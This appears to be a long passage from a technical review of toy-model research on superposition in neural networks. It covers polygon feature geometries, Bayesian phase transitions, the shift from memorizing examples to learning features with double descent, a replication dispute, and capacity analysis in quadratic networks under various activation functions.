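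Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, tested the sum on a much larger scale. They trained 3,200 networks, each with 1,024 equally important features, across 32 values of m from 16 to 512 and 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In all of them, the dimensionalities added up to approximately m. The team also proved that if the total is exactly m, the features divide into groups at right angles to each other, and the directions within each group are spread evenly, forming a tight frame. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers at Redwood Research had already shown in 2022 that a total of m forces this division. Those researchers had independently defined the same quantity, which they called capacity, as a limited resource that a network divides among its features.

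The theorem assumes that training uses up all the available dimensionality, which Ivanov and colleagues observed in trained networks but did not derive. They also found small deviations at high sparsity, where a few features spread across several groups. The theorem is also limited because it separates two features into different groups only if the groups differ in how tightly they are packed. Thirty opposed pairs with directions of equal length count as one group of 60 features in 30 dimensions, as would 60 evenly spread directions with no pairs among them. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that even spreading identifies the shape uniquely only for simplices (the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and so on), and they use further properties of the overlaps to tell other shapes apart. Efficient use of the space therefore explains the sum and the fractions, but the small size of the shapes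 has to come from the penalty for interference.

### Changing one feature out of five

Elhage and colleagues wrote that this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that at least some of it was peculiar to their network. One reason for suspicion is that they made all the features identical, and symmetrical data are likely to produce symmetrical solutions. Features of real data surely differ in frequency and importance.

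They therefore tried disturbing the symmetry. With five features in two dimensions, equal importance and a density of 0.05, the best solution is a regular pentagon. Varying the density of one feature while leaving the other four alone stretched the pentagon but did not turn it into another shape. The other directions moved away from that feature when it became more frequent, which gave it more room, and moved closer when it became rarer.

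Below a certain density, the five-feature arrangement collapsed. The rare feature's direction shrank to zero, and the other four features formed two opposed pairs. To test whether the change was discontinuous, the researchers tracked the loss of each arrangement across it. The two loss curves cross, so the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other, as it did in the two-feature map.

Training with only two hidden dimensions often ended in a poor solution, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The failed runs were still useful because they showed the loss of the worse arrangement on either side of the jump.

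The pentagon's behaviour suggests that unequal features produce distorted versions of the regular shapes, with jumps between them. The regular shapes therefore seem relevant beyond identical data, though this evidence covers only the case where a single feature differs from the rest. Shi and colleagues describe the list of shapes as tentative and stress that the arrangement depends on the training objective and the data; correlated features, for example, form clusters and cycles.

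Even identical features don't always form clean shapes. In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original authors, reported a brief follow-up in which the number of features competing for space, n, strongly influenced how clean the shapes were. More competition often produced cleaner shapes, especially at high sparsity, and so did longer training. So n matters here even if it hardly affects how many features are represented. A blurred plot could mean that the regular shapes are not the best solution, or just that training stopped before reaching them. Telling which requires knowing the best solutions without relying on training.

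### Regular polygons as critical points

In October 2023, Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss at the sparse extreme, where each input has only one active feature. Each output before the ReLU is then a straight-line function of that feature's value, so one can calculate where the ReLU cuts the line off and integrate the squared error exactly.

For two hidden dimensions, Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss. At a critical point, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so training does not immediately move away. A critical point can be a minimum or a saddle, from which some small step lowers the loss, so the proof does not show that each polygon is the best solution. They conjecture that beyond eight features, a polygon with one corner per feature is a critical point only if the number of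 corners is a multiple of four.

With six features, the formula gives the loss as the sum of each feature's contribution, divided by 18. A dropped feature contributes 1. A corner of a square contributes nothing, because its only overlap is negative. The best pentagon has directions of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, and each of its corners contributes about 0.047. This is mostly because the negative bias distorts the feature's own signal, and partly because the feature leaks into its two neighbours. A corner of the best hexagon contributes about 0.145.

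| Polygon (n = 6, m = 2) | Contribution of the corners | Contribution of dropped features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 2 | 0.1111 |
| Pentagon | 0.237 | 1 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 0.867 | 0 | 0.0482 |

Each additional corner makes the other features less accurate, but up to six corners this adds less error than dropping a feature would. When collisions never happen, the square's two opposed pairs represent four features perfectly, but its total error is higher than the hexagon's because it leaves out two features.

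The same numbers allow a rough estimate of when the pentagon in the one-feature experiment should collapse. If the odd feature appears r times as often as each of the others, then, up to a common factor, the regular pentagon has a loss of 0.047 × (4 + r), and dropping the odd feature gives a loss of r. The two are equal when r is about 0.2, so the odd feature would have to be around five times rarer than the others. Allowing the pentagon to deform would lower this threshold for r, while the occasional collisions at a density of 0.05 would raise it.

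### The number of examples at which the hexagon takes over

With unlimited data, the hexagon is better than the pentagon for six features. Chen and colleagues asked which would be more probable given only T training examples. They used a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of training one network. That probability depends on a prior (what one considers plausible before seeing any data) and on how well the weights fit the examples.

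The probability of a pentagon is then the total over all settings close to a pentagon. This total depends on how well pentagons fit, and also on how many settings are nearly as good. A solution that fits slightly worse can still be more probable if there is much more room around it. Singular learning theory expresses this trade-off as a free energy:

F ≈ T·L + λ log T + c

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. L is the loss, and c collects terms that change little with T. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity. A large λ means the weights must be set precisely in many directions, so the region of good settings shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

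For these two polygons, the complexity λ is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. The network has 18 parameters: 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the whole arrangement never changes the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon and a complexity of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature has a negative bias that keeps its output at zero. Its two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a complexity of 7.

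| | Loss L | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only as the logarithm of T. With few examples the pentagon is more probable, and with many the hexagon is. Ignoring the constants, the switch comes where

0.02055 × T = 1.5 × log T

This holds at about T = 445, where both sides are close to 9.15.

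Chen and colleagues randomly sampled thousands of weight settings in proportion to their probability, using ten different datasets for each value of T. They classified each setting mainly by counting the corners of the outline formed by its six directions. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between T = 600 and T = 700.

That is well above 445, and the constants account for most of the gap. The prior made large weights less plausible, and the hexagon has longer directions and larger biases than the pentagon, so the hexagon's free energy rises by about 2.75. This moves the predicted switch to T = 601, at the lower edge of the observed range.

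The agreement is good, but it depends on a constant that changes the prediction by about a third. Chen and colleagues write that such terms are not well understood and assume that the main part comes from the prior. The free-energy formula is exact only in the limit of many examples. Below about 400 examples, many of the sampled settings didn't resemble any known polygon, and with 4,000 the sampler tended to get stuck at the first polygon it found. The cleanest test is therefore a single switch within a fairly narrow range of example counts. With five features, the calculation and the sampling also agreed on a switch from the square to the pentagon.

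### Sudden drops during training

Elhage and colleagues also saw another kind of jump, during the training of a single network. They tracked the dimensionality of each feature in a network that ended up with all its features in opposed pairs. The dimensionalities changed little for long stretches, then some changed suddenly, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more clearly at the second. Wu and Mossing also reproduced these jumps. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made up of many small jumps like these, too many to see separately.

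The polygons explain these jumps. The slope of the loss is zero at a critical point, so training slows near one and the loss curve flattens. Once the weights drift far enough away, the loss falls quickly until they approach the next critical point. For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points, most of them variants of the square with different biases. They then started 400 training runs from widely varied weights, and the runs levelled off at loss values from the catalogue. In one typical sequence, a network stayed near a square with one positive bias, at a loss of 0.104, and then moved to the pentagon, at a loss of 0.069.

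In all the transitions Chen and colleagues saw, the loss fell and the estimated complexity rose. The switch from pentagon to hexagon as T grows goes in the same direction. They therefore proposed that a Bayesian switch between the same two solutions underlies every jump during training. They found this plausible for most of the observed jumps but inconclusive for two, where the predicted switch would occur with too few examples for the formula to be reliable.

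The reverse does not hold, because the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the best-confirmed one in the Bayesian analysis, never occurred during Chen and colleagues' training runs. There may be a barrier of higher loss between the two polygons, or the step may be improbable. Only a minority of 30 runs had a transition of any kind, even though the researchers had started those runs near a square to encourage transitions.

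Neubauer and Assis ran into the same difficulty in *toy models of superposition 2*, an informal and unfinished project. They did 4,000 training runs with six features and two dimensions at varying sparsities, starting half from a hexagon and half from a square with random noise. The best solutions they found changed as the inputs grew denser, from hexagons at sparsities of 0.964 and above to a pentagon at 0.938 and squares at 0.811. The runs that started from a noisy square seldom found the hexagon, even where it was best. Many of these runs had features with small weights and large negative biases, whose outputs stayed at zero. ReLU passes no training signal back through such an output, so these features remained stuck. A few extra runs suggested that a larger step size would have produced hexagons more often.

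Neubauer and Assis's hexagon differs from the one that Chen and colleagues studied. It has directions of length √2 and biases of −1, and they describe it as the true best solution that the earlier classification had missed. But their features were either fully on or off. When a single feature has the value 1, its output is 2 − 1 = 1 and each neighbour gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. At a value of ½, the same weights give an output of 0, and the feature is lost. With values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, this hexagon has a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.048 for the one in the earlier paper. Both networks learn hexagons, but the lengths of the directions and how strongly the biases suppress weak signals depend on the values the features can take.

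## Varying the amount of data: from memorized examples to general features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on unlimited data, so learning individual examples had no benefit. Chen and colleagues limited T, the number of training examples, but each of their inputs had exactly one active feature, so learning an example was much the same as learning a feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues limited T for inputs with several active features. They report that networks trained on little data store whole training examples, rather than features, in superposition.

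The purpose of varying the amount of data was to understand overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples well but does badly on new inputs. One question is where a language model stores a passage that it can recite word for word. The model could reserve one neuron for each memorized passage, but that would be extremely inefficient. Superposition looked more promising, because two memorized passages never occur at the same time and so can't interfere with each other.

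The network was the same as before, with 10,000 equally important features and, in most experiments, two hidden dimensions. At a sparsity of 0.999, an average input has ten active features. Henighan and colleagues scaled every input to length 1, which makes examples easier to memorize. They trained each network for 50,000 updates, using the whole dataset for every update, with a step size that rose briefly and then fell to zero. They also applied mild weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. They had to tune the setup carefully to get the effect, and they chose the task to make it as extreme as possible.

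### The same networks, plotted by example

Following Elhage and colleagues, the researchers plotted the feature directions of networks trained on few examples and saw a messy scatter. When they instead plotted the hidden vector h = Wx for each of the T training examples, the vectors sat at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides.

This is possible because the data is sparse. Two random inputs share np² = 0.01 active features on average, so hardly any examples in a small dataset overlap. Each active feature therefore belongs to a single example, and the network can treat the whole example as one feature that is either fully on or fully off.

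A short calculation shows how the polygon stores them. Suppose the T hidden vectors have length r, and each feature has a bias of −c times its value in the one example that contains it. When the input is example i, the features of example j come out at their true values multiplied by

ReLU(hᵢ·hⱼ − c)

This factor has to be 1 for the example itself and 0 for all the others, including the nearest neighbours on the polygon. The shortest vectors that achieve this have

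r² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T)) and c = r² − 1

For six examples, r is √2 and c is 1, which gives the same hexagon that Neubauer and Assis found for six on/off features. For 30 examples, r is about 6.8. For 100, r is about 22.5, and the network produces the correct output of 1 by subtracting 506 from 507. Henighan and colleagues note that the network could memorize any number of examples in this way if the examples were all at right angles to each other and the computer had unlimited numerical precision. In the networks they trained, the hidden vectors were longest at around T = 30.

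### Three regimes

To follow the change from examples to features, the researchers applied the feature dimensionality formula to training examples, with hidden vectors in place of feature directions:

D(example i) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

As with features, each example in a regular polygon has a dimensionality of m/T, which is 2/T here.

With small datasets, the examples followed this line closely and every feature had a dimensionality near zero. With about 5,000 examples or more, five features instead formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Each of the five had a dimensionality noticeably below the 2/5 of a perfect pentagon, probably because thousands of tiny overlaps with the ignored features add up in the denominator. The examples' hidden vectors also traced a pentagon, but only because most inputs contain at most one of the five features. From about 700 to 5,000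 examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape.

### Why more data can make the network worse

Test loss, the error on new inputs, was highest in the middle regime, so a network trained on 2,000 examples could do worse than one trained on 200. Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random datasets for each value of T and averaged the results, so one unusual dataset does not explain the peak.

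The bump is small in absolute terms. Because every input has length 1, an output of all zeros has a loss of 1. Five features out of 10,000 carry on average 0.05 percent of an input's squared length, so even a network that reconstructed them perfectly would lower the loss only to about 0.9995. The loss peaked at about 1.01, so the middle networks did slightly worse than outputting all zeros.

A test loss that rises and then falls again is an example of double descent. Researchers know it best from experiments in which they enlarge the model, but it also occurs when they add data. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, explain it for linear regression, where the loss spikes when the number of training examples equals the number of parameters. Near that point, the training data usually vary a little, but only a little, along some direction. The model can fit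 the data exactly only by putting a large coefficient on that direction, and the coefficient magnifies whatever the model can't represent. For a test input x, the resulting error is

Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) (x·vᵣ) (uᵣ·E)

Here σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along direction vᵣ, and E lists the errors that even the best possible linear model makes on the training examples. uᵣ·E is the part of those errors that falls on direction r. The sum becomes large only if σᵣ is small for some direction, the test input extends along that direction, and part of the errors falls on it. Schaeffer and colleagues removed each of the three conditions in turn, on one synthetic and three real datasets, and each time the spike disappeared. With fewer examples, the training inputs don't vary along the direction with the small σᵣ and the model gives it no weight, while with more examples the model can estimate its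 coefficient well.

The toy network's data has no noise, because the input and the target are identical. Henighan and colleagues suggest that compression acts as noise, since two numbers can't represent 10,000 features. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that an unavoidable error is necessary, but add that it need not be random. They also object to treating storing examples as the opposite of generalizing. An overparameterized linear regression computes its answer from the similarities between training examples, and it often predicts new cases well.

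Their formula doesn't strictly apply to a network with a ReLU, but the polygon calculation has a similar weakness. The correct output is a small difference between large numbers, so an unfamiliar input whose hidden vector is slightly too long can produce a very large output.

### Varying data and dimensions together

Training with only two hidden dimensions (m = 2) sometimes failed, for instance by leaving the examples on two circles of different sizes. Henighan and colleagues therefore varied T and m together, again training four networks at each point. The bump in test loss became a ridge across the map, with regions where adding either data or hidden dimensions raised the loss. Training was much more consistent above m = 3, so double descent is not just a side effect of failed training with very few hidden dimensions.

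The height of the ridge depends on weight decay and training length, neither of which is on an axis. At m = 4, reducing weight decay or training longer made the bump larger, and raising weight decay to 1.0 removed it. Both effects match earlier work on double descent. The effect of weight decay also fits the explanation from linear regression, where a penalty on large weights stops the model from relying on poorly measured directions.

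These dependencies limit what we can infer about large models from the bump. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is not expected when developers use measures such as early stopping, and that this may be why researchers generally do not see it when they measure how language models improve with scale. Such models could still shift from storing examples to storing features without any rise in test loss.

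### A replication that disagrees about the numbers

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the m = 2 experiment and published the results in a comment on the paper. He found the same three regimes in the same order, with similar shapes but quite different numbers.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| General features appear | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
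| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

The biases in Jermyn's networks also peaked at roughly three times the size. He ran the experiment several times with the same result and, as far as he could tell, followed the published description exactly.

Henighan and colleagues replied that some setting must differ, though they didn't know which, and that "we only really care about the existence of the transition". They thus conceded that the values 700 and 5,000 are not established, since a careful reader who follows the paper can get 100 and 20,000 instead. They still defended the claim that these networks go from storing examples to storing features, with a disordered stage in between. Jermyn's results support that claim better than an exact match would have, because the pattern appeared despite an unplanned difference in setup.

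But the reply gives too little weight to the difference. Something that neither side could identify changed the peak loss by a factor of about 5,000, so the description omits at least one influential setting. Anyone who wants to predict when a network will stop memorizing needs to know where the boundary lies, or at least what moves it, which is what Jermyn asked the authors.

### What sets the boundary

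They offered him two hypotheses about when general features take over. The first was that this happens when the network can no longer fit the examples into superposition, for instance because weight decay keeps the weights too small. The polygon calculation makes this plausible, since the vectors have to grow roughly in proportion to T. The second was that the network needs to see each feature several times, alongside different features. A feature that occurs only once appears with just one set of nine or so others, so nothing in the data separates it from them. If no two examples share a feature, the dataset is as consistent with T features, each seen once, as it is with the actual 10,000.

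The hypotheses differ in what should move the boundary. If weight decay limits the storage of examples, increasing the decay should make general features appear at smaller T. If repeated occurrences of a feature matter, the boundary should depend on T(1 − S), the expected number of times each feature occurs in the dataset.

Jermyn trained networks with different amounts of weight decay and plotted the highest feature dimensionality in each against T. The jump in dimensionality that marks where general features appear stayed at the same T. He then varied the sparsity and plotted the results against T(1 − S), the average number of times each feature occurs in the data. The jump came at about the same place for very different sparsities, at roughly ten occurrences per feature.

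The sweeps in the earlier sections mapped which solution occurs where. Jermyn used his sweep to choose between two explanations by varying a setting that should matter under one but not the other. The exact number of sightings is unimportant for this purpose, so the disagreement in the table matters little. At a density of 0.001, the paper's boundary of 5,000 corresponds to five sightings and Jermyn's 20,000 to twenty, on either side of his estimate of ten.

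The case against the first hypothesis is weaker than the case for the second, because overlap between examples, like weight decay, could stop a network from storing them. A typical example already shares an active feature with about one other example at T = 100, and with about seven at T = 700, while the perfect polygon requires examples to share no active features. Overlap might therefore explain where the middle regime begins, which Jermyn's tests did not cover.

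The fit was also weaker in networks with more hidden dimensions, where the curves for different sparsities lined up less neatly. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the highest feature dimensionality declined as the datasets grew beyond the boundary. Jermyn called the evidence suggestive and thought there might be more going on.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had also repeated the 2022 experiments, replicated most of the findings with 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99. He found similar arrangements of features and examples, and the same bump in test loss. The bump also appeared when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU between the layers, so he expects double descent in many settings. In his follow-up post, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, he reports that the bump came at exactly a tenth of the dataset size in the original paper, and he attributes this to having a tenth as many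 features. But he had also made each feature ten times more frequent, which would cause the same shift if the bump occurs when each feature has appeared ten times in the data. His inputs, like the original ones, had ten active features on average, so each feature appears an average of ten times when T = n. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the number of active features per input.

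### Examples that occur more than once

Real datasets contain duplicates, and Henighan and colleagues suggested that Jermyn test the effect of duplicates. He took datasets large enough for the network to learn general features and repeated some of the examples. Two or three copies of an example changed nothing. When one of 30,000 examples appeared five times, the network represented that example and four general features instead of five. When several examples were repeated, each replaced one feature. When more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features.

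A single network can therefore memorize some examples and represent others through general features, using the same two dimensions for both. The boundary between the regimes is less absolute than it appeared in the first sweep.

Jermyn estimated how many copies are necessary by comparing what the network gains from each choice. Because each input has length 1, perfectly memorizing an example that occurs R times removes R from the total loss. A general feature occurs about Tp times and on average makes up 1/(np) of an input's squared length, so representing it perfectly removes about T/n. Memorizing should win when

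R > T/n

up to a constant factor. The density cancels out. Jermyn tested this with 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999 and with 1,000 features at 0.99, and counted an example as memorized if its dimensionality was among the top 0.1 percent. The data were noisy, but in the larger datasets the dividing line followed R = 0.4 T/n. In the smaller ones, the networks needed more than T/n copies. The case with 30,000 examples fits that pattern, since T/n is 3, three copies had no effect and five did.

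If each example occurs once, R is 1 and the same argument puts the boundary near T = n. For inputs with ten active features, this agrees with the ten sightings per feature. The argument is too rough to replace the other explanation, because it compares one example with one feature, while a small network can store several examples arranged in a polygon.

Near the dividing line, Jermyn also saw networks memorize a repeated example early in training and later lose it. In the middle regime without duplicates, at T = 10,000, some networks briefly learned general features but lost them by the end of training. Someone who examined such a network at only one point in training could therefore assign it to the wrong regime.

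### Looking for memorized examples elsewhere

Example dimensionality is practical for real networks because it can be computed from the training examples without knowing the network's features. Chris Olah therefore tried it on a small network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Because real examples share features, he let the direction vary and took the highest value for each example, which is equivalent to Fred Zhang's leverage score with examples in place of features. Most digits had similar values, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than a typical digit, and these tended to be strangely drawn. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorized them, but he called the evidence far from conclusive.

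Hobbhahn's follow-up reproduced the curve and the odd digits at the top of it. But the curve looked almost the same in an untrained network with random weights, which could not yet have memorized anything, and training hardly changed the ranking of the digits. Leverage is a standard statistical way of finding outliers, and a strange digit probably has an unusual hidden vector even under random weights. A high score may therefore show only that the digit is unusual.

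In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial functions, once with the correct answers and once with the answers shuffled among the inputs, so that the network had no rule to learn and could only memorize. The original example dimensionality, without the search over directions, did not distinguish the two cases. It works in the toy network because the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and the network has only two dimensions to store them in. Nobody has shown that it detects memorization outside those conditions.

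Later work supports the contrast between stored examples and stored regularities better than it supports the measure. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed a two-layer ReLU network that removes noise from its inputs, a simplified version of the diffusion models that generate images. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples are well separated, the training loss has a local minimum where the weights are scaled copies of the examples. With far more examples than hidden units, the loss has a minimum where the weights instead capture the main directions in which each cluster of data varies. Training on five photographs of faces produced the first kind of weights, and training on 10,000 produced the second.

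Zhang and colleagues also proved that when some examples are duplicated, a single solution can store the duplicates and still capture the general structure of the rest. Jermyn had found the same mixture by experiment in the toy network. In the simplified diffusion model, however, each memorized example has a hidden unit almost to itself, so memorization involves no superposition. The toy network arranges its examples in polygons because it has to fit all of them into two dimensions.

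Work on diffusion models has also found more order in the middle regime than the toy network showed. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a series of models trained on increasingly large datasets. After the stage where the models copied training images and before the stage where they produced properly new ones, a third kind of output appeared, which the paper calls spurious. A spurious image matches no training example, yet the model returns to it from nearby starting points, as it does to a memorized image.

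## Changing the activation function: which parts of the diagram survive

In the sweeps discussed so far, researchers varied the data and the size of the network but mostly kept a ReLU readout that had to reproduce the network's input. The patterns they found could therefore come from the ReLU or from the reconstruction task. In October 2022, a month after the first phase diagrams appeared, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, a team mainly from Redwood Research, replaced both in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They used neurons that square their input, had the network calculate a sum instead of reproducing its input, and derived the phase diagram analytically.

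### A task with an exact solution

The network receives n features and has to output a single number:

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It is a factor in the correct answer, not a weight on the error as in the original network. With n neurons the task would be easy, because each neuron could square one feature. But the network has only m neurons, and each of them squares a weighted sum of all the features. The output is the total of these squares plus a bias:

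y′ = ‖Wx‖² + b

Multiplying out the square gives a term ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ² for each feature, which should match vᵢxᵢ². It also gives a term (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ for each pair of different features, which the correct answer does not contain. These cross terms are this network's form of interference, and they are nonzero only when both features are active.

Scherlis and colleagues assumed that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected squared error is then

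L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where k is the average of xᵢ⁴. With a ReLU, one has to work out which outputs it sets to zero for each input and integrate over every case separately, as McGrath did for two features. Squaring has no such cutoff. The error is a polynomial, and its average depends on the data only through k.

The two sums are again the feature benefit and interference of the linear network. Density multiplied both in that network, so it had no effect on the best solution, but here k multiplies only the benefit.

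### Capacity as a budget

Capacity, Cᵢ, is the team's name for feature dimensionality, so no feature's capacity can exceed 1 and the total can't exceed m. If independent features of equal variance pass through W and then Wᵀ, with no activation function, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i and its reconstruction.

Writing ℓᵢ for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖², Scherlis and colleagues rearranged the loss into

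L = Σᵢ [ (k − 1)(ℓᵢ − vᵢ)² − 2ℓᵢ² + 2ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ ]

Each bracket concerns a single feature, and the other features affect it only through Cᵢ. Finding the best weights therefore amounts to dividing m units of capacity among n features. Increasing feature i's capacity lowers the loss at the rate 2ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ², its marginal return.

At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal return, because otherwise moving a little capacity to a feature with a higher return would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its return is below that level even for the first small amount. If its return is still above that level when it has a full dimension, it keeps the full dimension, because it can't use more. The capacity budget therefore produces the three outcomes in the original diagram, where a feature is ignored, shares dimensions, or gets a full dimension.

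This reasoning assumes diminishing returns, where each additional unit of capacity is worth less than the one before. With increasing returns, equal sharing is unstable. Moving a little capacity from one feature to another makes further capacity worth more to the feature that gained and less to the one that lost, so the benefit of moving more grows. This continues until every feature has either a full dimension or no capacity.

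The budget argument also requires that extra capacity never hurts and that some W exists for every division of the budget. Joe Benton, one of the paper's authors, proved that such a W exists for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m. The argument does not depend on squaring, so it could apply to other networks. The formulas for how much capacity each feature gets are less general. Shi and colleagues note that these formulas require independent features and the quadratic network. They add that a feature's capacity does not by itself show how accurately a network can reconstruct it.

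### When sharing pays

The number k is a feature's kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the average fourth power, and it is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. It is 1 for a variable that is always 1 or −1, 1.8 for a uniform variable and 3 for a normal (bell-shaped) one. Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its values are rescaled to keep the variance at 1, its kurtosis is divided by p, which gives 1.8/p for uniform values.

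Two equally important features and one neuron are enough to show what kurtosis does. With both importances at 1, dropping one feature gives a loss of k − 1. Storing the two as an opposed pair, with directions of the best length, gives

4(k − 1)/(k + 1)

The pair has a lower loss than dropping a feature only if k is greater than 3. At k = 9, the pair has a loss of 3.2, compared with 8 for dropping a feature. At k = 1.8, the value for uniform features that are always active, the pair's loss is 1.14, compared with 0.8 for dropping a feature.

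Scherlis and colleagues showed that the same kurtosis threshold of 3 applies to any number of features. Above 3, returns diminish and features can share dimensions. Below 3, returns increase, so the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none. At exactly 3, returns are constant, and sharing can at best match giving out whole dimensions. Uniform features can therefore share dimensions only if their density is below 0.6.

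The reason is the same as in the two-feature case. Before rescaling, the benefit is roughly proportional to p for rare features, while interference is proportional to p². The quadratic network has no ReLU to remove negative overlaps, but its interference comes from products of two features, which are zero unless both features are active.

Sparse features aren't strictly necessary. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, almost never gives a value of exactly zero, yet its kurtosis is 6. Uniform features at a density of 0.3 have the same kurtosis, so the two kinds of data are interchangeable for this network.

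### Six features and three neurons

For their phase diagram, Scherlis and colleagues gave one feature the importance V and all the others the importance 1. While every feature shares, the capacity of the odd one is

C₁ = ((k − 3)m + 2n)V / ((k − 3)(n − 1 + V)) − 2/(k − 3)

With six features, three neurons and a kurtosis of 9 (uniform features at a density of 0.2), this becomes

C₁ = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

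At V = 1 the result is 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2, as expected when six identical features share three dimensions. The odd feature gets a full dimension when 5V/(5 + V) reaches 4/3, at V = 20/11 (about 1.82). Its capacity falls to zero at V = 5/14 (about 0.36).

When V is 1.5, capacity shifts to the odd feature because its marginal return is higher. If every feature still had a capacity of 1/2, more capacity would lower the loss at a rate of 11.5 for the odd feature and 5.1 for each of the others. Moving capacity to the odd feature brings the rates together at about 6.0, where it has a capacity of 0.82 and the other five have 0.44 each.

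Repeating the calculation at other densities gives the borders of the phase diagram:

| Density (uniform features) | Kurtosis | Ignored below V = | Full dimension above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

As features become sparser, the lower border approaches zero, so even a very unimportant feature gets some capacity. The upper border never exceeds (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. In the sparse limit, the network divides its m dimensions in proportion to importance, so at V = 2.5 the odd feature's share is exactly one dimension.

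### Comparing the two diagrams

The calculated diagram agreed with the one the team obtained by training quadratic networks. They then trained networks on Elhage and colleagues' reconstruction task and the team's own calculation task, using squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed version of ReLU used in many language models) as activation functions. For the calculation task, they also changed the function in the correct answer.

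On their own task, the three functions gave diagrams of the same general shape. At mild sparsity, a feature jumps from being ignored to having a full dimension as its importance rises. At greater sparsity, there is a region between these two where features share dimensions. The original diagram has the same three regions in the same order.

The borders are different. With six features in three dimensions, the original network kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. In the quadratic network, this stops at V = 2.5. The scales are not quite the same, because ignoring a feature in the quadratic network adds (k − 1)v² to the loss. Ignoring a feature 2.5 times as important therefore adds 6.25 times as much loss, which is still far below the orders of magnitude in the original network.

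The transitions also differ. When the original network starts to store a feature in an opposed pair, the feature's capacity jumps to about 1/2 and stays there over a large region of the map. In the quadratic network, capacity rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the region of sharing, and jumps only when kurtosis is 3 or less. This matters for Elhage and colleagues' hope that a sharp boundary would make superposition removable, because sharing in the quadratic network fades gradually but still reaches exactly zero at a definite setting.

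The geometry changes most. The original network arranges its features in many small blocks at right angles, such as opposed pairs and polyhedra, while the quadratic network puts all its shared features in one large block. A large block can divide capacity in any proportions, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. In small blocks the lengths are freer, but the capacities within each block must add up to a whole number. At V = 1.5 in the worked case, the odd feature has a capacity of 0.82. Capacities in an opposed pair add up to 1, so a partner there would be left with 0.18 instead of 0.44.

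In the quadratic network, the best squared lengths are proportional to capacity anyway, so a large block does not raise the loss. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the original network benefits from the freer lengths. Another reason is that the quadratic network's loss squares every overlap, so it penalizes negative overlaps as much as positive ones. For six equally important features in three dimensions, three opposed pairs have the same loss as any other even spread of equally long directions. With a ReLU, the pairs have a lower loss than the other arrangements because their overlaps are all negative.

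The difference matters for interpretability because researchers can choose axes that each mix only a few features when the features form small blocks, but not when they form one large block.

### What an activation function has to do

Sachan found earlier that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. This is compatible with the shared shape, since regions can keep their order while their sizes change a great deal, although some activation functions change more than the sizes.

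Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, replaced only the ReLU, keeping the reconstruction task and the original design. In the map for two features and one dimension, ReLU gave superposition at almost every relative importance when the density was below 0.1. GeLU and the similar SiLU left large areas where the dimension represented only one feature, even with very sparse inputs. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, gave a map much like ReLU's. Tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, gave almost no superposition. Its map resembled that of a linear network, except for a thin strip where the two features were about equally important.

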